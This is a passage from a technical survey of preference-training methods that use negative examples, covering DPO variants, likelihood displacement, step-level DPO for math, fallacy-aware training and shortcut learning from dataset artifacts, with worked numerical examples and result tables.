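where $N$ is the set of negatives and $\alpha$ is their weight. (The published formula also includes a temperature, but it cancels out.) Suppose two positives have perplexities of 10 and 12, so that $c$ is 11, and one negative has a perplexity of 12. With $\alpha = 1$, the loss is 0.41. If the negative's perplexity rises to 16, the loss falls to 0.01. But it falls by the same amount if the negative's perplexity drops to 6, which would make the toxic sentence more likely. The formula rewards distance from the positives in either direction.

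In practice, training mostly made the toxic sentences less likely, as intended. For Mistral-7B, perplexity rose from 5.04 to 7.94 on toxic validation text and from 3.03 to 3.59 on harmless validation text, so the harmless sentences also became somewhat less likely.

To test generation, Klein and Nabi gave each model toxic statements to continue. They used HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, to judge the continuations and another program to measure how similar they were in meaning to the prompt. Very high similarity usually means the model is repeating the prompt, and very low similarity suggests it is writing nonsense. These are the results for Mistral-7B.

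| Training | Toxic continuations | Similarity to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 0.48 |
| Positives only | 65.1% | 0.77 |
| Negatives only | 0.0% | 0.08 |
| Contrastive, one positive and one negative at a time | 17.2% | 0.50 |
| Contrastive, best settings | 4.3% | 0.40 |
| DPO | 7.4% | 0.32 |
| PPO | 13.9% | 0.35 |

Training on positives alone nearly doubled the toxicity, which Klein and Nabi attribute to the model copying more of the prompt. This is a rather weak test of supervised fine-tuning, because the positives were separate harmless sentences, none of which showed how to continue a toxic statement politely. Training on negatives alone eliminated toxicity, but only because the model then wrote nothing except strings of single characters.

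The contrastive loss did much better than either of its halves alone. Its advantage over DPO is less certain, since the standard deviation across training runs was 1.0 points for the contrastive loss and 3.0 for DPO.

The side effects on Mistral-7B were small. Its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 71% to 68%, and its score on GSM8K fell from 35% to 34%. The side effects on Llama-2-7B were larger. Its toxicity fell from 76.9% to 11.4%, but its similarity score fell from 0.84 to 0.24, and Klein and Nabi associate scores below 0.3 with degenerate text. Some of the drop in toxicity may therefore come from degenerate text, as with the perfect score from negatives alone. Falcon-7B's similarity score remained higher, at 0.46, but 36.6% of its continuations were still toxic, down from 58.9%.

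### Fallacious arguments

*A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation* by Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024) has a better baseline. They first fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and Mistral models on 1,968 short arguments for or against a given position, then trained them further on pairs that contrasted these arguments with fallacious ones. Every comparison is therefore with a model that had already learned from the same positives.

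ChatGPT wrote four fallacious arguments for each original, which gave 7,872 pairs. The prompt named a type of fallacy, defined it and gave examples. One of the 13 types was false causality, as in "I've never had the flu because I take my vitamins every day." The most common type, at 18% of the negatives, was faulty generalization, which draws a broad conclusion from too little evidence.

Mouchel and colleagues tried several preference losses, including CPO, which resembles DPO but has no reference model, and KTO, which learns from outputs labelled good or bad individually. They then added a classification task to CPO and called the result fallacy-informed preference optimization (FIPO). A small extra layer takes the model's hidden state after the last word of an argument and predicts which type of fallacy it contains, if any. For a valid argument $y_w$ and a fallacious argument $y_l$ of type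 $k$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FIPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} - \lambda\,\bigl[\,w_0 \log P_0(y_w) + w_k \log P_k(y_l)\,\bigr].$$

$P_0$ is the predicted probability of "not a fallacy", $P_k$ is the predicted probability of fallacy type $k$, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the added task. The weight $w_k$ is the share of type $k$ in the training data, so mistakes about common fallacies count most. Valid arguments get a weight $w_0$ equal to that of the rarest type.

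GPT-4 looked for fallacies in 400 new arguments from each model.

| Training | Llama-2, all fallacies | Llama-2, faulty generalizations | Mistral, all fallacies | Mistral, faulty generalizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 34.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% | 23.0% |
| DPO | 31.0% | 21.0% | 33.8% | 24.0% |
| PPO | 26.0% | 17.5% | 29.0% | 22.3% |
| KTO | 27.8% | 21.0% | 27.8% | 21.0% |
| CPO | 28.0% | 19.3% | 30.0% | 22.3% |
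| FIPO | 17.0% | 7.0% | 19.5% | 9.5% |

DPO made little difference. Its improvement on Llama-2 was 14 arguments out of 400, and on Mistral it did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning. FIPO roughly halved the fallacies in Llama-2's arguments, but only by reducing faulty generalizations. The other types combined rose from 7% to 10% for Llama-2 and from 9.5% to 10% for Mistral. So the models learned to avoid one common error, but there is no sign that they got better at avoiding fallacies in general.

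It is also unclear why the classification task helped. Like the losses on hidden states, it doesn't act directly on what the model writes, so it can improve generation only through the shared parameters. Without the frequency weights, the fallacy rate was 29%, about the same as for CPO alone. But removing those weights also makes the added task several times stronger unless $\lambda$ is lowered to compensate, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of favouring common fallacies. Using equal numbers of each type raised the rate to 37.5%, but that version had only about a third of the data.

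Crowdworkers compared 200 arguments from each newly trained Llama-2 model with the supervised model's arguments on the same topics. Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed, and Mouchel and colleagues dropped pairs without a majority. FIPO won 46% of the comparisons and lost 23%. CPO won slightly more often (50.3%) but lost much more often (40.3%). The crowdworkers judged overall quality, so the results support the claim that FIPO's arguments were better, but not that they contained fewer fallacies.

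In a separate task that bears on the fallacy counts, the majority of annotators agreed with GPT-4's label 95.5% of the time. They saw the label before deciding whether they agreed, which probably made agreement more likely. When Mouchel and colleagues classified 200 arguments themselves, they found irrelevant reasoning more often than GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 often chose faulty generalization where they chose false causality.

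FIPO's fallacy rate was 45% on 100 topics from another debate collection, compared with 58% for the supervised model. KTO did about as well as FIPO (44%), while DPO (61%) and CPO (63%) did worse than the supervised model.

Prompting can also reduce fallacies, without the work of fine-tuning. Defining the fallacies in the prompt, with two examples and an instruction to avoid them, reduced the original Llama-2's fallacy rate from 55% to 21% on 100 topics, and Mistral's from 38% to 18%. FIPO has the advantage of needing no such prompt, but the models could evidently avoid many of these errors without any training on negatives.

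### Locating the error

Training can avoid penalizing the harmless words in a wrong output if the errors are marked exactly. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to mark the unfaithful phrases in summaries written by four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. It compared a baseline, supervised fine-tuning on the summaries with no marked phrases, with three methods that also use the unfaithful summaries. Gradient ascent reverses the supervised loss on the marked words, and unlikelihood training penalizes only those words. The third method fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on the unfaithful summaries and subtracts the resulting change in its parameters.

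In one dialogue, Robert offers to collect some balloons and asks Pam to text him the shop's address. In the baseline's summary, Robert provides the address, while the model with unlikelihood training correctly writes that he asked for it. Huang and colleagues report that all three methods improved faithfulness over the baseline and that unlikelihood training worked best. They measured faithfulness with three automatic metrics. One of them uses GPT-4o, which had also marked the training data, so a gain on that metric could partly reflect GPT-4o's tendencies.

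A program can check the final answer to a math problem, which makes finding errors more objective. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, with worked solutions. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on these solutions, then sampled wrong solutions from the resulting models.

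Finding the harmful step in a wrong solution requires many further attempts. For each step $i$, the procedure keeps the solution up to that point, has the model finish it repeatedly, and estimates the probability of success:

$$Q_i = \Pr(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{problem and steps } 1,\dots,i).$$

The advantage of step $i$ is $Q_i - Q_{i-1}$. In the earlier problem where John buys notebooks at a discount, the model might have a 90% chance of reaching the right answer after it correctly computes the price of $10.80. If it then computes his change using the undiscounted price of $12, that chance may drop to zero, so the step has an advantage of −0.9.

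Setlur and colleagues make each negative by cutting off a wrong solution after the first step with the lowest $Q$. To estimate $Q$, they count a success if any of five continuations from a step is right. A step from which the model recovers 30% of the time would then score 83%, so a low score means that the model hardly ever recovers. They used DPO to contrast each shortened solution with a complete right one, and called this per-step DPO.

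They also proved that DPO on pairs of single steps can be equivalent to reinforcement learning weighted by the advantage of each step. The proof assumes that both steps in a pair follow the same earlier steps and that the better step is chosen according to its advantage. Their practical method only approximates this, since the right solution in a pair need not share any steps with the wrong one.

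The "eight-fold" in the paper's full title refers to data. Per-step DPO reached about the same test accuracy as supervised fine-tuning on eight times as many synthetic problems. Setlur and colleagues estimated that error is proportional to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems, so eight times the data would reduce error by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. A model that gets 40% of the MATH problems wrong would then get about 36% wrong.

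Adding wrong examples accounts for a factor of four in the eight-fold gain, since supervised fine-tuning on the model's own right solutions was already worth twice the data. By the same formulas, that factor of four reduces the error by about 19% on GSM8K and 7% on MATH. The eight-fold figure also excludes the computation needed to sample eight wrong solutions per problem and many continuations for every step.

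Ordinary DPO, which pairs whole right and wrong solutions from the same models, did no better than supervised fine-tuning, and Setlur and colleagues could not fully prevent it from doing worse. So adding wrong solutions was not enough by itself. The extra information about individual steps also mattered, and some of it might improve supervised fine-tuning too if used to filter the right solutions.

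Solutions that reach the right answer can still contain wrong or irrelevant steps, which Setlur and colleagues call spurious steps. The answer checker accepts these solutions, and supervised fine-tuning then makes every step in them more likely. This may explain why adding more right solutions to a fixed set of problems eventually stopped helping, and hurt performance on GSM8K.

To test the explanation, Setlur and colleagues inserted spurious steps, which usually lead to wrong answers, into solutions that still ended correctly. The model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had supplied them, and often wrote more spurious steps. When a model continues from a spurious step, many of its attempts fail, so the step has a low $Q$ and can end up in a negative. Negatives can therefore correct a fault in the positives that checking final answers would miss.

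### What the two halves of DPO contribute

DPO's gradient has a positive term for the chosen output and a negative term for the rejected one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured what each term does over the course of training. They took the answers that the finished model writes to a set of new prompts and went back to earlier checkpoints to see whether each term was making those answers more or less likely. Their measure is

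$$\delta = \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the supervised loss on the finished model's answers and $\mathcal{L}$ is the term under study. A positive $\delta$ means that a small step on that term moves the model towards its eventual answers.

They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. For Pythia-2.8B, on new prompts from the same dataset, the positive term accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers, and the negative term had no clear effect on it. On prompts from a different dataset, the positive term at first moved both models towards their final answers while the negative term worked against this. The two terms later swapped roles, between steps 120 and 150 for Qwen3. The negatives therefore seem to matter most for generalisation to unfamiliar prompts, mainly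 late in training.

The finished model's answers may not be good ones, so Wang and colleagues also removed each term during the period when it was working against those answers. GPT-5.5 compared the resulting models' answers with those of the supervised models from which training had started. Training on only the positive term early on, or only the negative term later, gave a lower win rate than ordinary DPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that each term usefully restrains the other. The results are also direct evidence that the rejected outputs add something to the chosen ones, even early in training.

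A second experiment complicates this conclusion. Wang and colleagues designed a schedule that shifts weight from the positive to the negative term. For Qwen3-1.7B, the schedule uses only the positive term up to step 100 and only the negative term from step 200, yet it outperformed ordinary DPO. Even the schedules they did not select won 83.6% to 87.9% of comparisons, while DPO won 72.1%.

The schedule doubles the weight of whichever term remains, while the removal experiments left that weight unchanged, so some of the harm from removing a term may have come from weaker training overall. The win rates are also not corrected for length, so longer answers may have contributed to the gains.

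### Training on wrong answers alone

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) argues that developers should rely mainly on what people reject. The paper presents no new experiments but offers a general explanation for other researchers' results.

The argument starts by distinguishing preferences from prohibitions. Whether one answer is better than another depends on who is asking, what they know, and how they weigh qualities such as accuracy, tone and brevity. These qualities also affect one another, so no finite set of comparisons can fully specify the preference. A model trained on comparisons may learn a simpler feature that often goes with approval, such as agreeing with the user.

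Cheng argues that errors are different because a factual mistake or a contradiction is either present or absent, and one can check for it without knowing everything else that people value. Each new prohibition rules out more answers without readmitting any. After enough prohibitions, Cheng argues, almost any remaining answer should be acceptable.

The main evidence is *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025). According to Cheng, its method penalizes a model's wrong solutions without rewarding right ones, and matches PPO and GRPO on the MATH and AIME benchmarks. The proposed explanation is that the probability taken from wrong solutions goes to alternatives that were already fairly likely under the model.

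Whether penalizing a wrong word helps depends on which other words gain probability. Suppose that after "Arden is" a model gives "a" a probability of 0.5, "not" 0.3, and all other words 0.2. If training removes "a" and the rest grow in proportion, "not" rises to 0.6. But if the model started with "a" at 0.5, "not" at 0.02 and "an" at 0.4, the same penalty raises "an" to 0.8 and "not" to only 0.04. The model might then write "Arden is an accredited clinic in the region", which is just as wrong. The negative example contains no information about which word should gain, and real training doesn't guarantee that the others grow in proportion.

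Reinforcement learning can partly make up for this because the model keeps writing new answers. If the probability moves to another wrong answer, the model will soon write that answer and be penalised for it too. Once it writes mostly right answers, it receives few penalties. A fixed set of negatives does not change as the model's errors change. Mathematics also suits this approach because a program can check each new answer and a capable model already gives the right solution a reasonable probability.

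Wang and colleagues found that in PPO and GRPO, which train on answers the model has just generated, the negative term consistently pushed the model away from its final answers, while the positive term pushed it towards them. They think the negative term keeps the model exploring alternatives. In a method that trains only on a fixed set of unwanted answers, the negative term did move the model towards its final answers, but this effect weakened as training went on.

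Klein and Nabi's experiment also provides a counterexample to Cheng's claim that almost any remaining answer will be acceptable. A string of single characters contains no insult, so it satisfies a ban on toxic language but is useless. One could also ban gibberish, irrelevant answers and evasive ones, but a list that excludes every useless answer comes close to describing a good one.

Prohibitions are also less clear-cut in practice than the argument requires. A short rule can forbid false statements, but a model could write infinitely many of them, so it still has to generalize from a limited set of examples. Checking whether a statement breaks the rule is also often a matter of judgement. For example, GPT-4 and Mouchel and colleagues disagreed over types of fallacy.

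Cheng accepts that prohibitions may not capture helpfulness, creativity or tone. He proposes using them for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and using preferences for the rest. But avoiding toxic language is a safety goal, and the training had to include harmless sentences too for Mistral-7B to achieve it without losing the ability to write.

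## Why can training on a very similar pair make the right answer less likely?

DPO can lower its loss on a pair while making the chosen output less likely, as an earlier example showed. Suppose training with $\beta = 0.1$ starts from the reference model and changes the likelihoods of one pair's outputs as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen output | −12 | −12.5 |
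| Log-probability of the rejected output | −11 | −16 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.45 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.493 |

The loss falls, but the model is now about 39% less likely to write the chosen output. 83% of the two outputs' combined probability has moved to other outputs. The loss does not depend on whether those other outputs are good paraphrases, gibberish or falsehoods.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. For any model that minimizes the DPO loss, one can shrink the probabilities of all the outputs in the training data for a prompt by the same factor and move the freed probability to any outputs outside the data, and the model will still minimize the loss.

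In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect likelihood displacement, which they define as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen outputs while the loss improves. They call it benign if the outputs that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if those outputs are much worse.

### How an update can lower the chosen output

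Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the chosen output's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$g_w \cdot (g_w - g_l) = \lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l.$$

The first term comes from pushing the chosen output up, and the second is a side effect of pushing the rejected output down. The second term is larger than the first if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected output's gradient is long enough. Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The expression is then $1 - 1.6 = -0.6$, so the chosen output becomes less likely. The rejected output falls four times as fast, so the gap between the two still widens. With a cosine of 0.4, the expression is $+0.2$ and the chosen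 output becomes more likely.

Similarity alone is not enough to cause displacement. If the two outputs are identical, their gradients cancel and the pair has no effect.

Razin and colleagues first study single-token outputs to find out when the side effect dominates. They simplify the model by treating its hidden state as directly trainable. Training can then raise the score of "No" relative to "Never" in two ways, by changing the output layer's weights for the two words or by moving the hidden state. They prove that changing only the output layer never makes the chosen token less likely, so any fall in its probability must come from moving the hidden state.

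At the deciding token, the DPO loss directly pushes on only two scores. But the model computes every score from the same hidden state, so moving it changes the others too. The hidden state moves in the direction $w_{\text{No}} - w_{\text{Never}}$, where each $w$ is the output layer's list for that word. The score of any other word $z$ then changes in proportion to

$$w_z \cdot (w_{\text{No}} - w_{\text{Never}}).$$

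In an invented example, each word has only two numbers, the first for how negative it is and the second for how emphatic it is. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(-1, -1)$, and training moves the hidden state by half that difference.

| Word | Numbers | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | (2, 0) | −1 | 60% | 21% |
| "Never" | (3, 1) | −2 | 10% | 1% |
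| "Yes" | (−2, 0) | +1 | 30% | 78% |

The odds of "No" over "Never" rise from 6:1 to about 16:1, as the loss requires. But because "Never" is the more negative word, pushing the model away from it also pushes the model away from negation, and "Yes" gains the most probability.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. Their prompts gave the model a statement and asked for a one-token answer on whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

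| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
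| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The chosen token's probability fell in every case, but which tokens gained depended on the pair. When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability moved to harmless variants, such as "yes" without a capital. When they had similar meanings, some of it moved to words with the opposite meaning. The size of the fall is therefore not a reliable measure of the harm. For example, Llama-3-8B almost stopped writing "Yes" in its original spelling, but the tokens with notable gains all still meant yes.

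In these experiments, displacement occurred with one prompt and an 8-billion-parameter model, and it also occurred without the initial supervised fine-tuning. These results rule out some simpler explanations from other researchers, who had blamed models that were too small, training with many examples at once or the initial fine-tuning. Ren and Sutherland suggested in 2024 that pushing a rejected token down mainly raises the probability of tokens that are already likely. Razin and colleagues reply that in the simplified model behind that suggestion, where the hidden state is fixed, pushing the chosen token up always offsets this effect.

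Kim and colleagues got a milder result with a single pair. One DPO step made the chosen output more likely and the rejected one less likely. An output similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, and the others hardly changed. When they took one step on a whole dataset, many chosen outputs became less likely. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between outputs, which let an update for one pair affect another. One step is a much more limited test than a full training run, so the two findings are compatible.

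The theory also covers this kind of interference. For single-token outputs, Razin and colleagues show that training on a second pair usually makes the first pair's chosen token less likely if the second pair rejects that token, and can do so even if it doesn't. In a dataset about negation, "not" might be the right word in half the pairs and the wrong one in the rest, which would create many such conflicts.

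### Measuring similarity as the model represents it

For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \Bigl\langle \sum_k h^w_k,\; \sum_k h^l_k \Bigr\rangle - \Bigl\lVert \sum_k h^w_k \Bigr\rVert^2.$$

Here $h^w_k$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen output, $h^l_k$ is the same for the rejected output, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. The formula resembles the expression for the change in the chosen output's likelihood, with the signs reversed and hidden states in place of gradients, so a high score predicts that the chosen output will become less likely.

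In the full theory, each product of two hidden states has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. The score approximates this by setting every coefficient to 1. In the models and datasets tested, about 69% of the actual coefficients were positive on average.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, then trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen outputs became more likely after training on sets with low scores, but less likely as the scores rose, with the largest drops in the highest-scoring sets. The pattern held for three models and a second dataset.

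Length accounts for some of this. Almost all the products of hidden states are positive, so the CHES score tends to be high when the rejected output is longer than the chosen one. The test compared CHES with two other measures of similarity, but not with the difference in length. To filter data, Razin and colleagues use a length-normalized version, which replaces the sums of hidden states with averages and gives two identical outputs a score of zero.

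### How training on refusals reduced refusals

The clearest practical harm appeared when Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two.

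The models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, and the rejected answer was also right, as in a pair like "No" and "Never". After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on prompts held back for testing. Nothing in the data rewarded the models for being helpful, so the drop probably wasn't caused by the trade-off with helpfulness that safety training often involves.

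Razin and colleagues compared three ways to prevent the drop in refusals: keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, adding a supervised term for the chosen outputs, and replacing the pairs with human-labelled answers from various models. All three prevented the drop, and the filter raised the refusal rate more than the supervised term did. With the human-labelled answers, the chosen outputs also became more likely. The filter still worked when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusals fell again when it kept more.

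Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have higher CHES scores than mixed pairs, so the filter removed many of them. Discarding every pair whose two answers the judge had already labeled the same might have worked nearly as well. The comparison doesn't include this option, so it can't show how much the CHES score adds beyond those labels.

### Does a small edit distance cause displacement?

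An earlier explanation for displacement was similar wording. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Arden's positive and hard negative have an edit distance of one word. Razin and colleagues report that the 2024 paper *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues) showed in controlled settings that pairs with a small edit distance can lead to displacement.

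The Arden pair suggests how this could happen. DPO makes "clinic in the region" more likely after "Arden is not a" and less likely after "Arden is a". The model's hidden states are probably similar in the two contexts, so each change partly carries over to the other sentence. If the decrease has the stronger effect, "clinic in the region" becomes less likely in the correct sentence too.

However, Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict displacement in their tests on UltraFeedback. The chosen outputs nearly always became more likely, whether the pairs had a small, medium or large edit distance. *Smaug*'s explanation therefore doesn't extend to ordinary preference data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites both papers for the view that displacement is related to similarity under "model-dependent measures". This obscures the disagreement between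 them, because edit distance doesn't depend on a model.

The closest pairs in UltraFeedback may not be near misses, so the tests don't establish that one-word differences are safe. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from the dataset. In one, both the chosen and the rejected output are "Female." The pair's gradients cancel under DPO, so it can't cause displacement or have any other effect. In the other, the outputs are "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and "Dan got coke out of the cooler", which give the same answer. Such pairs provide little information about pairs in which one word makes the answer false.

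### Two good answers, or one good and one wrong

Displacement might seem to conflict with the gains that researchers have reported from training on similar pairs. But those pairs differed in quality or correctness, while most pairs in the refusal experiment did not. Compare two ways of training on Arden's positive:

- If the rejected output is "Arden is a clinic in the region", the difference between the outputs includes the error. Moving away from the rejected output should favour denials of the false claim, even if the exact wording of the positive loses probability.
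- If the rejected output is "Arden cannot be one of the region's clinics", both outputs are correct. Moving away from the rejected output can also mean moving away from the conclusion they share, so the false claim may gain.

The second pair contains a false negative. This kind of mistake teaches the model to avoid a good paraphrase, and it can also make the opposite claim more likely. Breaking ties between refusals at random hurt the models about as much as using the reward model did, so the harm was not caused by how the reward model ranked refusals.

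Training on a very similar pair can make the right answer less likely even when the other answer is wrong. In the earlier problem about notebooks, John's change is $9.20 and the wrong solution gives $8.00. If both amounts become less likely, nearly every amount that replaces them is wrong. Razin and colleagues make the same point about mathematics and reasoning, where so few outputs are right that lost probability almost always moves to wrong ones. Several groups had already found that DPO lowered benchmark scores in these areas.

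The choice of loss may therefore explain some of the mixed results with similar pairs. CLAIR's revised pairs helped more with APO-zero, which directly raises the probability of the chosen output, than with plain DPO. Displacement would produce this difference if it cancelled some of the benefit under DPO, though the difference was small on the second set of questions.

The CHES score doesn't measure correctness. A filter that keeps only dissimilar pairs would probably remove many good hard negatives along with the ties, since near misses are meant to resemble the right answer. Razin and colleagues did not test the filter on pairs built to differ in one checked error, and they leave open whether it helps with general instruction-following.

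In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a pair difficult if its two outputs have similar quality ratings, whatever their wording, so many of their difficult pairs are probably ties. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and the model did worse the closer the ratings were. They suspect displacement, but their training curves for these sets show the loss and the margin, which can both improve while the chosen output becomes less likely.

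MixDPO first uses DPO on the pairs with clearly different ratings, from the largest gap to the smallest. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on the chosen outputs of the 7,387 closest pairs. This makes sense for ties, because the chosen output is still a good example even when the comparison is meaningless. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate rose from 9.4% with DPO to 14.4% with MixDPO. The abstract reports consistent improvement, but the same model's win rate on Arena-Hard, another benchmark, fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. The method is also sensitive to the cutoff. Moving about 30,000 pairs to supervised fine-tuning lowered the AlpacaEval score to 3.8%, about where the model had started.

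### Changing the loss

Most other remedies either push the chosen output up harder or push the rejected one down less. *Smaug* proposed a loss called DPO-Positive, which differs from DPO only when the chosen output is less likely than under the reference model. In that case, the decline counts $1 + \lambda$ times in the margin, where $\lambda$ is a number the developer sets. In the example at the start of this section, $\lambda = 9$ would bring the loss back to 0.693, its value before training, so the trade would no longer be an improvement. With $\lambda = 5$ the loss would be 0.598, which is still lower than before training, so a small penalty discourages displacement but doesn't rule it out.

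DPO-Shift, the method of Yang and colleagues, reduces the weight of the rejected output instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(y_w) - f\,r(y_l)\bigr),$$

where $r(y)$ is $\beta$ times the difference between an output's log-probability under the trained model and under the reference model, and $f$ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of $f$ can stay fixed, or rise or fall steadily during training. With $f = 1$, this is ordinary DPO.

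The table applies these remedies to the earlier example, where the gradients had lengths 1 and 2 and the cosine between them was 0.8. It shows how fast each quantity would change during a small step, ignoring the pair's overall weight.

| Loss | Chosen output | Gap between the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.60 | +1.80 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.9$ | −0.44 | +1.56 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.625$ | 0 | +0.90 |
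| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 1$, once the chosen output has fallen | +0.40 | +1.20 |
| DPO with a supervised term of weight 0.05, at the start of training | +0.40 | +1.20 |

In this example, every change that protects the chosen output also slows the growth of the gap between the two outputs. Yang and colleagues prove that DPO-Shift involves this trade-off whenever the gradients meet two conditions, which they checked on UltraFeedback with Llama 3-8B. By their calculation, weakening the push on the rejected output helps the chosen one in 71.4% of pairs and slows the growth of the gap in 81.7%. They recommend keeping $f$ close to 1 and report better results than DPO on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and in direct comparisons of answers. In the table, though, setting $f$ to 0.9 slows the fall in the chosen output's probability but doesn't stop it.

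The gradients from an identical pair, such as the two copies of "Female.", cancel completely under standard DPO but only partly under DPO-Shift. The remaining gradient makes the output more likely, as weak supervised fine-tuning would. For a tie, this is much safer than lowering the probability of a good answer without restriction.

Proposals from 2026 differ on what to fix. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the rejected output's contribution under certain conditions, so that the chosen output keeps a useful training signal. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to a loss that doesn't fully account for the probability of outputs outside the data, and adds a term to correct this. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with other measures of how far the model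 has moved. *Normalized Rewards* also discusses why DPO improves what models write despite displacement. In open-ended conversation, where many answers are good, displacement may often be harmless.

These losses all take the labels as given, so any check that a rejected output is actually wrong has to happen when the pairs are built. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) trains models to reframe how people explain events. A language model scores several candidate outputs, and the best and worst form a pair only if their scores differ by at least 0.5, which should remove many ties. A second rule removes pairs with a ROUGE-L score above 0.95, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. The Arden pair scores about 0.93, so this rule would keep it. But if two outputs of more than 20 words differ by one substituted word, the rule removes the pair, even if that word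 is the only error in the rejected output.

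## How can a model learn the marks left by the way negatives were made?

Training can go wrong even when every label is correct. DPO's loss falls when chosen outputs become more likely relative to rejected ones, so a model can lower it by favoring any feature that is more common among the chosen outputs. With pairs like the simplest Arden one, it can do this by making "not" more likely everywhere. This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't make an output right.

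Every pair in the dataset reinforces such a shortcut, while only a few involve any particular piece of logic. DPO also gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, whether the margin comes from logic or from a preference for "not". Once the shortcut has separated the chosen response from the rejected one in each pair, the pairs have little further effect on the model.

The problem is older than preference training. Each example in an entailment dataset pairs a premise with a second sentence that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers usually wrote the second sentence, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) found that a simple classifier could often predict the label without seeing the premise. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction was "A woman is **not** taking money for any of her sticks." In *Product-of-Experts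 Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the strongest cues for contradiction are still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

Having language models write the sentences doesn't solve this. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar giveaways in datasets written by three language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on human ones, which suggests that the models leave similar marks.

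### How well one feature predicts the label

Suppose someone has to guess which of two outputs is the chosen one from a single feature, such as whether an output contains a bulleted list. They pick the output with the feature, or toss a coin if both or neither has it. (If the feature is commoner among rejected outputs, they pick the output without it.) Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that the guess is right with probability

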